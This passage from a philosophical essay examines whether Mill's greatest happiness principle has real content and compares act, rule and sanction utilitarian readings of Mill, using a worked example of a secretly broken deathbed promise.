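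Moore added that the fallacy does not refute the principle, which "may be true all the same". It only invalidates Bentham's reason for believing it. Moore also thought that such definitions close people's minds, because someone who believes that the meaning of a word has settled the matter will cut his opponents short with "This is not an open question" and never find out whether he has a better argument.

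Moore's own use of "right" in *Principia Ethica* was open to much the same complaint. He insisted that the word can mean nothing except "cause of a good result". If so, anyone who says that it would be wrong to do the act with the best results is contradicting herself. That is hard to believe. If someone told Anna that the funfair would do more good but that she would still be wrong to break her promise, we would understand the claim, even though the speaker might be mistaken. Moore later came to agree. In *Ethics* (1912) he still thought that the right act is always the one with the best results, but he treated this as a claim about right acts and no longer as what the word means.

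### What makes an act right

Utilitarians can make the same move. For centuries sailors used the word "scurvy" for a disease that made their gums bleed, without knowing what caused it. When doctors discovered that it came from a lack of vitamin C, they learned something about the disease rather than about the meaning of the word. A sailor who blamed damp air understood the word but was mistaken about the cause. In the same way, a utilitarian can let "right" keep its ordinary meaning and claim that promoting happiness is what makes acts right.

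Mill seems to have understood his principle as a claim, not just a definition. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he says that people who call an act "wrong" mean that a person deserves punishment for it, whether from the law, other people's opinion or his own conscience. This explanation does not mention happiness, so Mill still needs his principle to work out which acts are wrong.

Dryer separates two parts of Mill's claim. The first, which the maximising reading already contains, is that we should always do whatever would produce the most happiness. The second is that we should do it *because* it would. A religious believer could accept the first and deny the second if she thinks that God commands exactly the acts that make people happiest, but that they are right because he commands them. She and Mill would then agree about every actual act, but disagree about what would follow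 if there were no God, or if God wanted something other than happiness. Mill would say that cruelty would still be just as wrong, while the believer would have to say that nothing would be wrong in a world without God.

The principle has content because it rules out duties that benefit nobody. Suppose that Anna's friend had made her promise to burn the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, nobody would gain from her keeping it, and keeping it would make Anna neither happier nor a better person. On Mill's principle, she has no duty to burn the money. Many people would say that she has at least some duty to do it, because she promised. Both sides know what "duty" means, and they cannot both be right. Similarly, some religious moralists would defend a penance or a fast that leaves no one better off, but Mill could not.

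Part of the principle might still be a definition, in a subtler way. Mill's main support for the principle is that happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake. To conclude anything about what we should do from this, he needs a further premise, that we should do whatever has the most desirable consequences. Dryer notes that Mill never states this premise, and suggests that Mill might have defended it as true by analysis, in two steps. The first is that an act should be done if and only if doing it would be more desirable on the whole than doing anything else. The second is that doing it would be more desirable if and only if its consequences would be more desirable. If both steps are true by definition, all of the principle's content comes from the claim that happiness alone is desirable for its own sake.

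The second step is doubtful, though. Dryer supports it by observing that nobody can deny that an act's results affect how desirable it is to do. This is true, but the results need not settle how desirable it is. A person could accept that the funfair would have better results and still think that breaking a promise is undesirable whatever the results. So the missing premise is a real claim, and a deontologist rejects it. Brink similarly argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even if happiness were the only thing desirable for its own sake, we would know what is good but still need an argument about duty.

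### From "desired" to "desirable"

In his fourth chapter, Mill argues that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. Philosophers usually call this argument his "proof", though he had already warned readers not to expect a strict one. We can show that medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, he wrote, "but how is it possible to prove that health is good?" The argument has three steps, and if a word changes its meaning at any of them, the conclusion could become empty.

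Mill's first step is an analogy. He says that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. People desire happiness, so he concludes that happiness is desirable.

Moore thought that Mill had "certainly" committed the naturalistic fallacy, and his main evidence was Mill's analogy between "visible" and "desirable". "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring", not "able to be desired", and people desire many things that are not worth desiring, such as revenge. If Mill meant "able to be desired", he showed only that people can desire happiness, which nobody doubted. If he meant "worth desiring", his conclusion is a substantive claim, but the analogy does not establish it.

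The best reply starts from Mill's wording. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) points out that he moves from the "only proof" that things are visible to the "sole evidence" that they are desirable, and evidence can fall short of proof. If happiness were not worth desiring, all of humanity would have made the same enormous mistake, which seems unlikely. Brink adds that our desires often reflect judgments about what is valuable. The desires that survive reflection may therefore be our best test of value, though a fallible one. The analogy with sight then partly holds, because seeing an oasis is good evidence that one is there, even though it is sometimes a mirage.

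This reply defends the step by making its claim more modest. But if desire is evidence of value, it is evidence that everything people desire on reflection has value. Most people also want to know the truth about their own lives and to have friends who are not pretending. Mill's argument therefore depends mostly on its third step, which has to show that people want these things only as means to happiness or as parts of it.

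### From each person's happiness to everyone's

The step before that has done the most harm to Mill's reputation. He says the only reason we can give for calling the general happiness desirable is that each person wants their own happiness. He concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to "the aggregate of all persons".

Critics reply that an aggregate of persons has no desires, and that even if it did, we could not infer them from its members' desires. Every player in a lottery wants to win, but it does not follow that the players as a body want everyone to win. Brink adds that if my happiness is good for me and the general happiness is good for the aggregate, the natural conclusion would be that I should pursue my happiness and the aggregate should pursue the general happiness. That would prescribe egoism to individuals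 and utilitarianism only to mankind as a whole.

In 1868 Henry Jones wrote to Mill to ask about the passage. Mill answered that he had meant only that "since A's happiness is a good, B's a good, C's a good", and so on, the sum of all these goods must be a good. He had not meant that every person's happiness is a good to every other person, though he thought it would be in a good state of society and education.

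On this account, Mill does not need a group mind. If three people have £5, £10 and £20 in the bank, there is £35 in the bank, even though nobody has £35. But the letter also changes the premise from the book's claim that each person's happiness is a good *to that person* to the claim that A's happiness is simply a good. An egoist could agree that other people's happiness exists and that everyone's happiness comes to a certain total, and still ask why she should care about any happiness except her own. Mill's sum also relies on the assumption he defended against Spencer, that the happiness of different people can be added together.

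Sidgwick felt this difficulty keenly. Mill was the first moral philosopher he followed, and he was attracted to two of Mill's claims, that each person does seek his own happiness and that each person ought to seek the general happiness. In notes that his editor printed in the preface to *The Methods of Ethics*, he recalled that he did not at first see the conflict between them, because Mill used the same words, "pleasure" and "happiness", for both. He never found an argument that would force an egoist to accept the second claim. He believed that it is reasonable to aim at happiness generally, but no more strongly than he believed that it is reasonable to aim at one's own.

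Brink thinks the objections to the traditional reading are so obvious that we should look for a better reading. On his interpretation, Mill is contrasting the point of view of prudence, which is partial and so aims at the agent's own happiness, with that of morality, which is impartial and so aims at happiness as such, whoever has it. If morality aims at happiness as such, each of us has a moral duty to promote it. Mill then does not have to derive concern for others from self-interest or suppose that mankind has desires. Brink finds support in the fifth chapter, where Mill says that impartiality is "involved in the very meaning of Utility".

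That phrase might revive the charge of tautology. If "morality" simply means "impartial concern for happiness", it is true by definition that morality requires us to promote happiness, and an egoist can answer that she has no interest in morality so defined. But Brink's argument does not need such a rich definition. Perhaps anyone who takes a moral point of view must be impartial in some way. The claim that being impartial means adding up everyone's happiness goes further, and some people deny it. Anna would be impartial in a legitimate sense if she held herself to the same rule about promises as everybody else. Brink accepts that one might question whether utilitarianism is the only or the best way to understand impartiality. His reading gives Mill a better argument, which is not true merely by definition, but it uses the utilitarian view of impartiality as a premise that an opponent will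 ask Mill to defend.

### Virtue and money

The third step is the claim that happiness is the only thing people desire for its own sake. Mill admits that this looks false, since some people want virtue for its own sake, misers want money that way, and others want power or fame. He holds that people should want virtue for its own sake, because those who do so do most for the happiness of others.

Mill explains this by the association of ideas. A man first wants money for what it will buy. After years of connecting money with everything he enjoys, he comes to want the money itself, and may go hungry rather than spend it. Money has then become part of his happiness, according to Mill. Virtue, music or health can become part of a person's happiness in the same way. The things people want for their own sake are therefore parts of happiness, not alternatives to it.

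The step depends on what "part of happiness" means. It could mean that the miser enjoys having the money and would be wretched without it. This is a claim about misers, and we might discover that some of them get no pleasure from their gold. Or it could mean that whatever a person wants for its own sake counts as part of his happiness because he wants it. Imagine a widow who wants to know how her husband died, although she is sure that the truth will make her miserable for the rest of her life. On the second reading, knowing is part of her happiness. Nothing anyone could want would be a counterexample, because Mill would have defined "happiness" as "whatever people want for its own sake".

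Widening the word in this way makes the claim about human desires trivial. The moral principle still has some content, since "promote whatever people want for its own sake" rules out, for example, a duty to do something that nobody wants done. But the principle becomes much easier to interpret in ways that suit different conclusions.

Suppose Anna wants to keep her promise for its own sake. If we count only pleasure, this wish matters only if she would enjoy keeping the promise or feel bad about breaking it. On the wide reading, keeping it adds to her happiness even if it pleases nobody. Keeping it means choosing the reading room, which is 400 units behind the funfair, so she should keep it if her wish is worth 401 units and break it if her wish is worth 399. If we can measure the wish before deciding what she should do, she can still use the principle to decide. But someone who has already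 decided that she must keep her promise can assign the wish 401 units. If everyone may choose the figure to suit their verdict, the principle is compatible with every moral view, including Whewell's.

Mill had accused Bentham of this kind of mistake in "Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy," where he discussed Bentham's axiom that people always act according to their interests. Since Bentham counted sympathy for others as an interest, Mill wrote, the axiom amounted only to the "very trivial proposition" that people do whatever they are most inclined to do.

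Macaulay had made the same complaint about Mill's father, James Mill, four years earlier. One man goes without dinner to add a shilling to a hundred thousand pounds, and another runs into debt to give balls and masquerades. If we say that both acted from self-interest, we learn only that "a man had rather do what he had rather do". If we narrow "self-interest" until it leaves out some motive that people really have, the doctrine is no longer trivial but becomes false. Macaulay said the same of "happiness", "pain and pleasure" and "objects of desire". He accused James Mill of using such words in the wide sense to make his starting point undeniable, and then in the narrow sense to draw his conclusions.

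### Are desire and pleasure the same thing?

The end of John Stuart Mill's proof may have a similar problem. Mill says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are, "in strictness of language", two ways of naming the same psychological fact. If he means that the two expressions are synonyms, then "people desire only what they find pleasant" means that people desire only what they desire, and he has repeated what he took to be Bentham's mistake.

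But Mill also says that this is a question of fact and experience, which we must answer by carefully observing ourselves and other people. Two names can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, which people learned only by observation. If Mill is reporting a discovery of this kind, his claim has content and is open to refutation. This seems the better reading, since nobody needs practised self-observation to find out what their own words mean.

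Like the widow, a smoker who still craves cigarettes long after he has stopped enjoying them is a difficulty for Mill. Mill can answer the smoker case by distinguishing desire from will. He says that we can go on willing from habit what we once willed because we desired it, and that people of settled virtue likewise keep to their purposes without thinking of any pleasure. But the widow has never been in this position before, so she has had no chance to form a habit. Mill might insist that she finds the idea of knowing pleasant, or at least finds not knowing more painful. That may be true of some widows, but if he insists that it must be true of all of them, whatever they report and however they behave, he is no longer appealing to observation.

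Later experiments also count against treating wanting and enjoying as one fact. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats that have lost almost all of their dopamine stop seeking food, yet still respond to sugar on the tongue with the movements that normally go with enjoying it. Wanting and enjoying seem to depend on partly different processes in the brain. This is the sort of evidence Mill invited, though he could reply that he was talking about whether the *idea* of a thing is pleasant beforehand, which is difficult to test in rats.

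Even if Mill were right that we find pleasant whatever we desire, it would not follow that pleasure is what we desire. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore gives the example of a glass of port. The thought of drinking it may give him pleasure now, and this pleasure may help cause his desire, but what he desires is the wine. Similarly, Anna may be glad at the thought of her friend's wish coming true. She is glad because she cares about the wish, so her gladness can hardly be the only thing she wants.

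Mill himself drew a very similar distinction in an 1869 note to his father's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He wrote that the pleasure we take in another person's pleasure is of course our own, but that it is a mistake to suppose we consciously refer it to ourselves. He used the point to show that people are not always selfish. It also shows how someone can take pleasure in a thing without having wanted it for the sake of the pleasure. A hedonist who wants to rely on the proof has to deny that this ever happens.

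### Which versions have content, and what they cost

The charge about "right" is easier to answer. If the word keeps its ordinary meaning, the principle is a substantive claim, because people can understand it and deny it without contradicting themselves. But the utilitarian then can't win the argument by definition. She has to defend the view that only an act's results bear on whether it is right, and Mill doesn't defend that view in his fourth chapter.

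"Happiness" is harder, because Mill's proof and his moral principle place different demands on the word. The proof requires a sense wide enough to cover everything people want, but the principle requires one narrow enough, or at least fixed enough, to rule something out.

Each of the three accounts of happiness in Mill's work can give the principle content, but each raises a different problem. If happiness is pleasure, the principle rules out a great deal, but the claim that people desire nothing else is probably false. A hedonist can answer that the widow wants something that is not good in itself, but must then admit that desire is weaker evidence of value than Mill thought. If happiness is getting what one wants, the last step of the proof is trivially true, and the principle has content provided that we measure people's wants before we reach a verdict. But it is no longer a hedonist principle,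 and it gives weight to wishes whose fulfilment pleases nobody. If happiness is the use of one's higher capacities, the principle also has content, but many people show little desire for that kind of life, so Mill would have to rely only on the desires of his competent judges.

Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. It seems best to keep that definition and drop the claim that nobody wants anything else for its own sake. On this version of the principle, Anna's wish to keep her word counts only for the pleasure or pain it would bring to her or anyone else. Someone who thinks it counts for more disagrees with Mill about morality rather than about the meaning of words.

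## How happiness determines duty: single acts, rules and punishment

Mill doubted that people could usually aim at happiness directly. In *Bentham* (1838), he called it "much too complex and indefinite an end" to pursue except through "various secondary ends". Truthfulness, security and keeping one's word are good candidates. They are easier to recognise than happiness, and people who disagree about the foundation of morality often agree about them, as Mill and Whewell agreed that we should tell the truth. Mill explained this agreement by saying that human beings are "more nearly of one nature, than of one opinion about their own nature".

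Mill's main remedy for the vagueness of the greatest happiness principle was to rely on secondary principles, which are rules definite enough to follow, and to use the greatest happiness principle to justify and correct them. He did not try to define happiness so exactly that anyone could work out the right act from the definition.

### How secondary principles work

Rules save time, but Mill's argument for them in 1838 is mostly that they prevent error. When people try to estimate directly how an act will affect human happiness, he says, they usually attach most importance to the effects that "can most easily be pointed to and individually identified", which may not be the largest. Anna made this mistake when she counted 20 readers and 500 visitors, whom she could picture, but left out any loss of trust in promises because she could not point to anyone who would suffer from it. The rule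 that we should keep our promises corrects her sum because it is based on long experience of what happens when people break them. Mill explains the rule against lying in a similar way, saying that a lie is wrong because it misleads someone and because it tends to destroy "the confidence of man in man".

A person who has learned such rules usually follows them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she should occasionally check that a rule still does the good that justified it. For example, a ban on lending at interest may protect people in a village where only the desperate borrow, but do harm in a town where people borrow to start businesses.

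Mill also allows exceptions to rules. In an 1837 review that Eggleston quotes, Mill and the historian George Grote argue that anyone who judges right and wrong by consequences must accept "the possibility of exceptions" to every rule that follows from this test. They add that someone who wilfully ignores the special circumstances of a case, and so does needless harm, cannot excuse himself "by pleading that he had the general rule in his favour". This supports scholars who think Mill would set a rule aside in an unusual case even when no other rule conflicts with it.

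Mill did not want people to make exceptions lightly, though. In *Utilitarianism* he permits a lie, such as one that hides bad news from a dangerously ill person, if it would save someone from "great and unmerited evil". He adds that we should openly recognise the exception and, if possible, define its limits, so that it does not spread and weaken people's trust in one another. The exception then becomes part of a more detailed rule.

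When two rules conflict, Mill wants us to appeal to the greatest happiness principle. Suppose a man has promised to return a book by noon, and on the way he sees a child fall into a canal. He can't both keep his promise and save the child, and neither rule determines which one should give way. But he can compare what people would lose if he broke each rule, and he can see without measuring that a drowned child is a greater loss than a late book.

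Anna's conflict is harder. She should keep her promises, but she should also do as much good as she can with money she holds for other people's benefit. To choose, she has to decide whether breaking her promise would do more harm than the 400 units of extra pleasure the funfair would give. This is a weakness in Mill's remedy, because he recommends rules on the grounds that happiness is too indefinite to weigh directly, but when the rules conflict he sends us back to weighing it. He can reply that a conflict narrows the question, since Anna needs to know only whether the harm is more or less than 400 units, not how happy the whole town will be. That helps when the difference is large, but if she can tell only that the harm is between 300 and 500 units, she is not much better off than before.

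Secondary principles also leave open what makes an act a duty. Two utilitarians could keep their promises out of habit and agree about when to make exceptions, but disagree about why a particular broken promise is wrong. One might say it is wrong because of its effects, and the other because it breaks a useful rule. Mill's readers have found support in his work for both answers, and for a third that depends on the effects of punishment.

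### Act utilitarianism

An act utilitarian judges each act by its own effects:

*An act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would produce more happiness.*

On this reading, a secondary principle is only a guide to which acts those are. Eggleston notes that Mill calls rules "corollaries" of the first principle and "direction-posts". This vocabulary fits the reading well, since a traveller who knows that a signpost points the wrong way should ignore it. Mill also criticised George Berkeley for taking rules too seriously. Berkeley had argued in 1712 that subjects must never rebel against their rulers, because general obedience serves human well-being. Mill agreed that general rules are important, but wrote in 1871 that Berkeley "was misled by an exaggerated application" of that doctrine.

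The best evidence for the act reading is Mill's 1872 letter to Venn, where he agrees that we should test an action by its own consequences and not by what would follow if everyone did the same. The full letter, in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVII*, is less one-sided. Just before this remark, Mill offers to defend Kant's maxim that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. Venn had apparently objected that a man may rightly become a clergyman, although it would be a disaster if everyone did. Mill answers that Kant meant only that our conduct should fall under some rule that would benefit everyone if everyone followed it. Here the rule would be to choose a profession that suits one's abilities and circumstances.

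That sounds like rule utilitarianism, but Mill is explaining what Kant meant. He then introduces the test by particular consequences as a separate point, on which he agrees with Venn. He also says that the harmful tendency of breaking a moral rule outweighs the good it does "unless in very extreme cases". If breaking the rule were wrong whatever its effects, Mill would have no reason to weigh them. So the letter still favours the act reading, though less decisively than the usual quotation suggests.

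#### Anna's share of the harm

On Eggleston's account of the letter, Mill assigns each tax evader an equal share of the harm that evasion does. Anna could treat broken promises the same way. Suppose that 1,000 people each break a serious promise in a year, and that the resulting distrust reduces total happiness by 300,000 units. Each broken promise then has a share of 300. Subtracting this from the funfair's 1,000 units leaves 700, which is more than the reading room's 600, so on the act reading Anna should break her promise. She should keep it if her share is more than 400. For example, if the total harm were 450,000 units, her share would be 450, and the funfair would produce only 550 units after subtracting it.

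Mill was confident that such sums would usually support keeping the rule, but he was comparing the harm with what he calls the "private good" of the person who breaks it, such as the little money a tax evader keeps. Anna's broken promise would benefit 500 other people, so Mill's confidence does not obviously apply to her case.

#### If nobody finds out

Anna's breach would also be secret. Her friend is dead, nobody else knows about the promise, and the town would see only a funfair. Her case therefore differs from tax evasion. An unpaid tax leaves the treasury short whether or not anyone discovers the evasion, so each evader causes part of the harm. Distrust, however, depends on what people believe, so if nobody ever learns what Anna did, other people will trust promises as much as if she had kept hers.

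Mill touches on this at the end of the letter, where he writes that people's feeling of security suffers from every known violation of a good rule, and also from "the belief that such violations ever occur". This belief can do harm, since a dying man who suspects that people secretly break deathbed promises may find no comfort in one, even if he has never heard of a case. But Anna's secret breach would not create or strengthen the belief in anyone else. If we divide the harm equally among all broken promises, we attribute to hers harm that it did not cause.

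In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gave a good reason to distrust the idea that each person in a group gets an equal share of the credit for what the group achieves. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Three are already there, and a fourth will join them if I do not. If I join instead, my equal share of the rescue is 25 lives. But I could go elsewhere and save ten people by myself. Although ten is less than 25, I should obviously save the ten, because the miners will survive either way. An act utilitarian judges my act by the difference it makes.

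Anna should therefore ask what difference a secret breach would make. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone finds an old letter from her friend, and the town would lose 30,000 units in the scandal, the expected loss is 300 units. The breach might also change Anna herself. She would know from her own case how little such promises can be worth, and she might find the next one easier to break. If these losses total less than 400 units, the funfair is still the right choice on the act reading. Secrecy removes the kind of harm on which Mill mainly relied, though it does not make the breach harmless.

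Many people will think this is backwards, since a friend who breaks her word only when nobody can find out seems worse than one who does it openly. An act utilitarian can agree that the secretive friend has a worse character, and that we have good reason to discourage such characters, but she can't say that the secrecy makes the act itself worse.

### Rule utilitarianism

A rule utilitarian uses happiness to choose rules, and then uses the rules to judge acts:

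*An act is right if and only if it conforms to the rules that would produce the most happiness if people generally accepted them.*

Eggleston distinguishes this version, which judges acts by an ideal code, from one that judges them by a society's actual rules, as long as those rules promote happiness. Suppose the best rule would let promises to the dead lapse after ten years, but people in Anna's town treat them as binding for life, and this custom also does some good. In the eleventh year, the ideal version would allow Anna to build the funfair, but the actual one would not.

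In section 2 we saw that Urmson based a rule-utilitarian reading partly on the word "tend", and that this argument is weak. A passage in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* is much better evidence for that reading. Mill discusses things that people refrain from doing for moral reasons, "though the consequences in the particular case might be beneficial". He says that an intelligent person should be aware that such an act is "of a class which, if practised generally, would be generally injurious", and he calls this "the ground of the obligation" to refrain. So Mill seems to accept that an act can do good and still be wrong because it belongs to a harmful class.

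Eggleston mentions two ways to resist this conclusion. The first is that Mill says only that the person should be aware of these facts, not that she would be wrong to go ahead. The second is that by "obligation" he might mean the feeling of being obliged. The second seems strained, because the ground of an obligation is normally what makes it a real obligation. An act utilitarian would do better to stress "might be". If Anna can't be sure that her breach is one of the beneficial ones, the general harmfulness of broken promises is good evidence that it is not. The abstinence passage then agrees with the letter to Venn. But Mill calls the harmfulness of the class the ground of the obligation, which would be strange if he meant it only as evidence.

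Mill comes close to the rule reading again in *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that some virtuous acts cause more pain than pleasure in the particular case, and that we can justify them only because "on the whole more happiness will exist in the world" if people develop feelings that sometimes make them "regardless of happiness". For example, a person who feels strongly about keeping her word will sometimes keep it when breaking it would do more good. The feeling could still be worth having if people couldn't have it without occasionally acting against the general happiness.

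Here Mill says that feelings, as well as rules, can justify acts that reduce happiness. An act utilitarian would have to call these wrong acts by people with admirable characters. That view is consistent, but Mill calls the acts themselves "virtuous" and justifiable, which suggests that he did not consider them wrong.

The main objection to rule utilitarianism is that it seems to put rules ahead of their purpose. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart complained in 1956 that it involves "a form of superstitious rule-worship". If we adopted a rule only to make people happy, and we know that breaking it this time would make them happier, we seem to have no reason to keep it.

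A rule utilitarian could write an exception into the rule for each such case. But if she adds every useful exception, the rule becomes "keep your promises unless breaking them would produce more happiness", and she reaches the same verdicts as an act utilitarian. She can avoid this by arguing that we choose rules for real people, who would misuse such a broad exception to suit themselves. The best rule would then contain only exceptions that ordinary people can apply reliably.

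This explains why rule and act utilitarianism can disagree, but it does not fully answer Smart. If Anna knows that her case is exceptional, other people's bad judgment is a reason not to publicise the exception, but it is less clearly a reason for her to keep her promise. Mill's remarks about exceptions favour Smart, because the man who he says cannot excuse himself by appealing to the general rule has done exactly what a simple kind of rule utilitarianism would require.

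### Sanction utilitarianism

The third reading starts from Mill's remark that when we call an act wrong, we mean that the person who did it deserves punishment, if only from his own conscience. The remark comes from the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as often neglected, although it contains a central statement of Mill's view of morality. In paragraph 14 of that chapter, Mill calls this link with punishment "the real turning point" between morality and "simple expediency", meaning what is merely useful or advisable. He says we may demand a duty from a person "as one exacts a debt".

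So far this explains only what we mean by "wrong". To turn it into a utilitarian theory, we need to know when people ought to be punished, and a natural answer is when punishing them makes the world happier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mill does not specify whether punishment must have the best results available or just do more good than harm. Suppose that scolding a careless neighbour would produce a net gain of 20 units of happiness, but a friendly word would produce 30. His carelessness is wrong if punishment only has to do more good than harm, but not if it must have the best results available.

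If we require the best results, we still have to choose between two versions, depending on whether we assess the punishment of a single act or the enforcement of a rule:

- *Act-based:* An act is wrong if and only if punishing or blaming the person who did it would produce more happiness than any other response.
- *Rule-based:* An act is wrong if and only if it breaks one of the rules that it would produce the most happiness to enforce by punishment or blame.

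Some of Mill's remarks support the rule-based version. In an 1859 letter that Eggleston cites, Mill describes a true moral feeling as pain at "violating a certain rule". He also says in *Utilitarianism* that every case of moral obligation involves some secondary principle.

#### Ten broken promises

Suppose Anna's breach would reduce happiness by 300 units in all, leaving the funfair with a total of 700, 100 more than the reading room. Nine other people also hold money they promised a dying friend to spend in a certain way. Each thinks he has found a better use for it but is wrong, because breaking his promise would produce 200 fewer units of happiness than keeping it. Nobody looking at the ten cases can tell which breach would increase happiness.

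Society can't teach people to feel guilty about only the nine harmful breaches. It can teach everyone to feel guilty about breaking a promise to the dying, or leave all ten alone. Suppose that blame would prevent all ten breaches, but that it costs 50 units for each person, in anxiety, guilt and the effort of moral education. Preventing the nine harmful breaches saves 1,800 units, preventing Anna's loses 100, and the blame costs 500:

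(9 × 200) − 100 − (10 × 50) = 1,200

The rule against breaking such promises is therefore worth enforcing. On the rule-based sanction reading, Anna's breach is wrong, even though it would produce 100 units more happiness than keeping her promise. Its secrecy does not change this. The law and public opinion cannot punish a secret breach, but Anna's conscience can, and Mill counts that as punishment.

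The act-based version can give a different result, because it considers only what would happen if Anna blamed herself after building the funfair. If her guilt reduces happiness by 50 units and has no other effect, it does more harm than good, and her breach is not wrong. But if it also stops her from breaking another promise later, which would have reduced happiness by 200 units, it produces a net gain of 150, so her first breach is wrong.

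Anna's breach is also wrong under rule utilitarianism, since people do better with a plain rule than with an exception that nine out of ten would misuse. The rule and sanction readings differ when blame does a lot of harm. If blaming each person reduced happiness by 200 units, enforcing the rule would lose 2,000 units and gain only 1,700. A sanction utilitarian would then say that none of the ten breaches is wrong. A rule utilitarian could still condemn them all if people could learn to accept the rule in a less harmful way, perhaps through praise for those who keep their promises.

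The act utilitarian verdict depends on what Anna knows. If she knows that hers is the exceptional case, breaking the promise is right. If she knows no more than everyone else, the average effect of a breach is (100 − 1,800) ÷ 10 = −170 units, so her breach is wrong on the act reading too if we judge it by its expected consequences. The readings therefore give different verdicts only if we judge by actual results or Anna has information that other people lack. Most people who break promises for the greater good believe they have such information, and in this example nine out of ten of them are mistaken.

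#### Who judges the punisher?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that sanction utilitarianism uses two different tests. The theory judges ordinary acts by whether we should punish them, but judges punishments by their own effects on happiness. Punishing someone is also an act, so if the theory covers all acts, a punishment should be wrong only if it would be best to punish the punisher.

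If Anna's aunt discovers the breach and reproaches her, causing 50 units of misery and doing no good, the act-based version implies that the aunt should not have done so. But suppose that criticising the aunt would start a family quarrel and make everyone even unhappier. Then nobody should blame her, so by the theory's own definition she has done nothing wrong. Under the theory, the reproach therefore seems both wrong and permissible. We could avoid this by always asking whether to punish the punisher, but then we would have to ask the same question about the next punisher, and so on forever.

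Mill has a reasonable reply, because he does not think that every "ought" is a moral one. In *A System of Logic* he divides the "Art of Life" into morality, prudence and aesthetics, which deal with the right, the expedient and the beautiful. The promotion of happiness is the standard for all three. So Mill could consistently say that the aunt's reproach was a bad idea, since it made people less happy, but not a moral wrong, since blaming her for it would make things worse. When he says that a wrongdoer "ought to be punished", "ought" would mean that punishing him is the best thing to do, not that somebody has a moral duty to do it.

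The reply removes the contradiction, but it makes an act's wrongness depend partly on facts about blame that seem to have little to do with the act. If any criticism of a cruel landowner made him crueller, the act-based version would imply that his cruelty is not wrong. The rule-based version handles this better, because a general rule against cruelty could still be worth enforcing even though blame makes this one man worse.

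### Doing more than duty requires

Most people believe that some good acts are optional. Eggleston gives the example of someone who spends twenty hours a week volunteering at a nursing home when he could be enjoying himself. We admire him, but we do not think that everyone who stays at home does wrong. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they go beyond duty.

Act utilitarianism does not allow for optional good acts, because it counts every act short of the best as wrong. This is a problem for reading Mill as an act utilitarian, since he believed in such acts. He called Comte a "morality-intoxicated man" for wanting to turn every useful act into a duty. In a passage quoted in *The Principle of Utility and Mill's Minimizing Utilitarianism* (Edwards, 1986), Mill says moral sanctions should only stop people from harming others or failing to do "such good as they have undertaken".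 Beyond that, he thought people could be good or heroic without limit, and that we should encourage such conduct but not demand it.

Both rule and sanction utilitarianism can explain why duty has limits. Eggleston points out that the best rules would share the work of making people happy among everyone, so that no one has to make up for all the people who do nothing. Demanding rules are also hard to teach, and people who find a morality impossible may give up on it. Sanction utilitarians can add that blaming everyone who spent an evening at home would cause a great deal of guilt and produce only a few more reluctant volunteers.

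Mill's treatment of self-regarding faults supports the same conclusion. In *On Liberty* he describes a man who is reckless with money and ruins himself with drink. An act utilitarian would normally have to say this man acts wrongly, because he makes himself much less happy than he could be. Mill says his faults are "not properly immoralities" unless they involve a breach of duty to others. We may pity or avoid him, but we should not treat him as a wrongdoer. Mill had already complained in his 1838 essay that moralists tend to judge acts only as right or wrong. He thought Brutus, the founder of the Roman republic, did something right and admirable, but not lovable, when he condemned his own sons for treason.

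Edwards concludes that Mill's morality aims to minimise harm, not to maximise happiness. On his reading, the greatest happiness principle ranks everything people might do as more or less desirable, but only a small part of what is desirable is also a duty. We must avoid harming people, prevent harm, make sure people have essentials such as food, security and basic education, and occasionally give to charity. Rules become moral rules only when breaking them does more harm than enforcing them.

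This reading makes good sense of what Mill says about Comte, but Edwards admits that Mill never quite stated the basic rule of duty that Edwards attributes to him, and some of its details may owe more to Edwards than to Mill. Mill wrote that the promotion of happiness "must be the criterion of morality, since a part is included in the whole". Edwards can accept this if the principle only helps to determine which duties are worth enforcing, though Mill's wording suggests a more direct connection between happiness and morality.

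The remark about good that people "have undertaken" fits Anna's case closely, because she undertook to build a reading room. Nobody has a claim on her for a funfair, however much 500 people would enjoy it. If she had made no promise and could keep the legacy without harming anyone, the standard Mill sets out in discussing Comte suggests that building either would be generous but not a duty. Because she promised the reading room, we may demand it from her.

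### Can act utilitarians explain paragraph 14?

Paragraph 14 is the hardest text for the act reading. In *Mill’s act-utilitarian interpreters on Utilitarianism chapter V paragraph 14*, Miller (2017) criticises attempts by Crisp, Brink and Piers Norris Turner to accommodate it. According to Eggleston, Miller's earlier work took the paragraph to support a rule-utilitarian reading.

In paragraph 14, Mill says that we call an act wrong only when we mean that the person ought to be punished for it, if only by their own conscience. This is a problem for act utilitarians. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brink defends act utilitarianism by separating an act from the further act of blaming someone for it. Suppose that breaking a promise would lose 450 units of happiness, so Anna should keep it, but that reproaching her for breaking it would only make her miserable. An act utilitarian can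 say that she did wrong and that we should not blame her. Similarly, an act utilitarian can say that a volunteer who gives ten hours instead of twenty technically does wrong but deserves praise. This view is sensible, but on Mill's account it is a contradiction to say that Anna did wrong and that nobody should punish her, not even her own conscience.

An act utilitarian might answer that conscience is a very mild punishment, and that it would be best for people to feel at least a little guilty whenever they could have done better. The two theories would then condemn the same acts. But Mill also says that we would like people to do some things, and may admire them for it, even though they are not bound to. If every shortfall deserved some guilt, there would be no such things.

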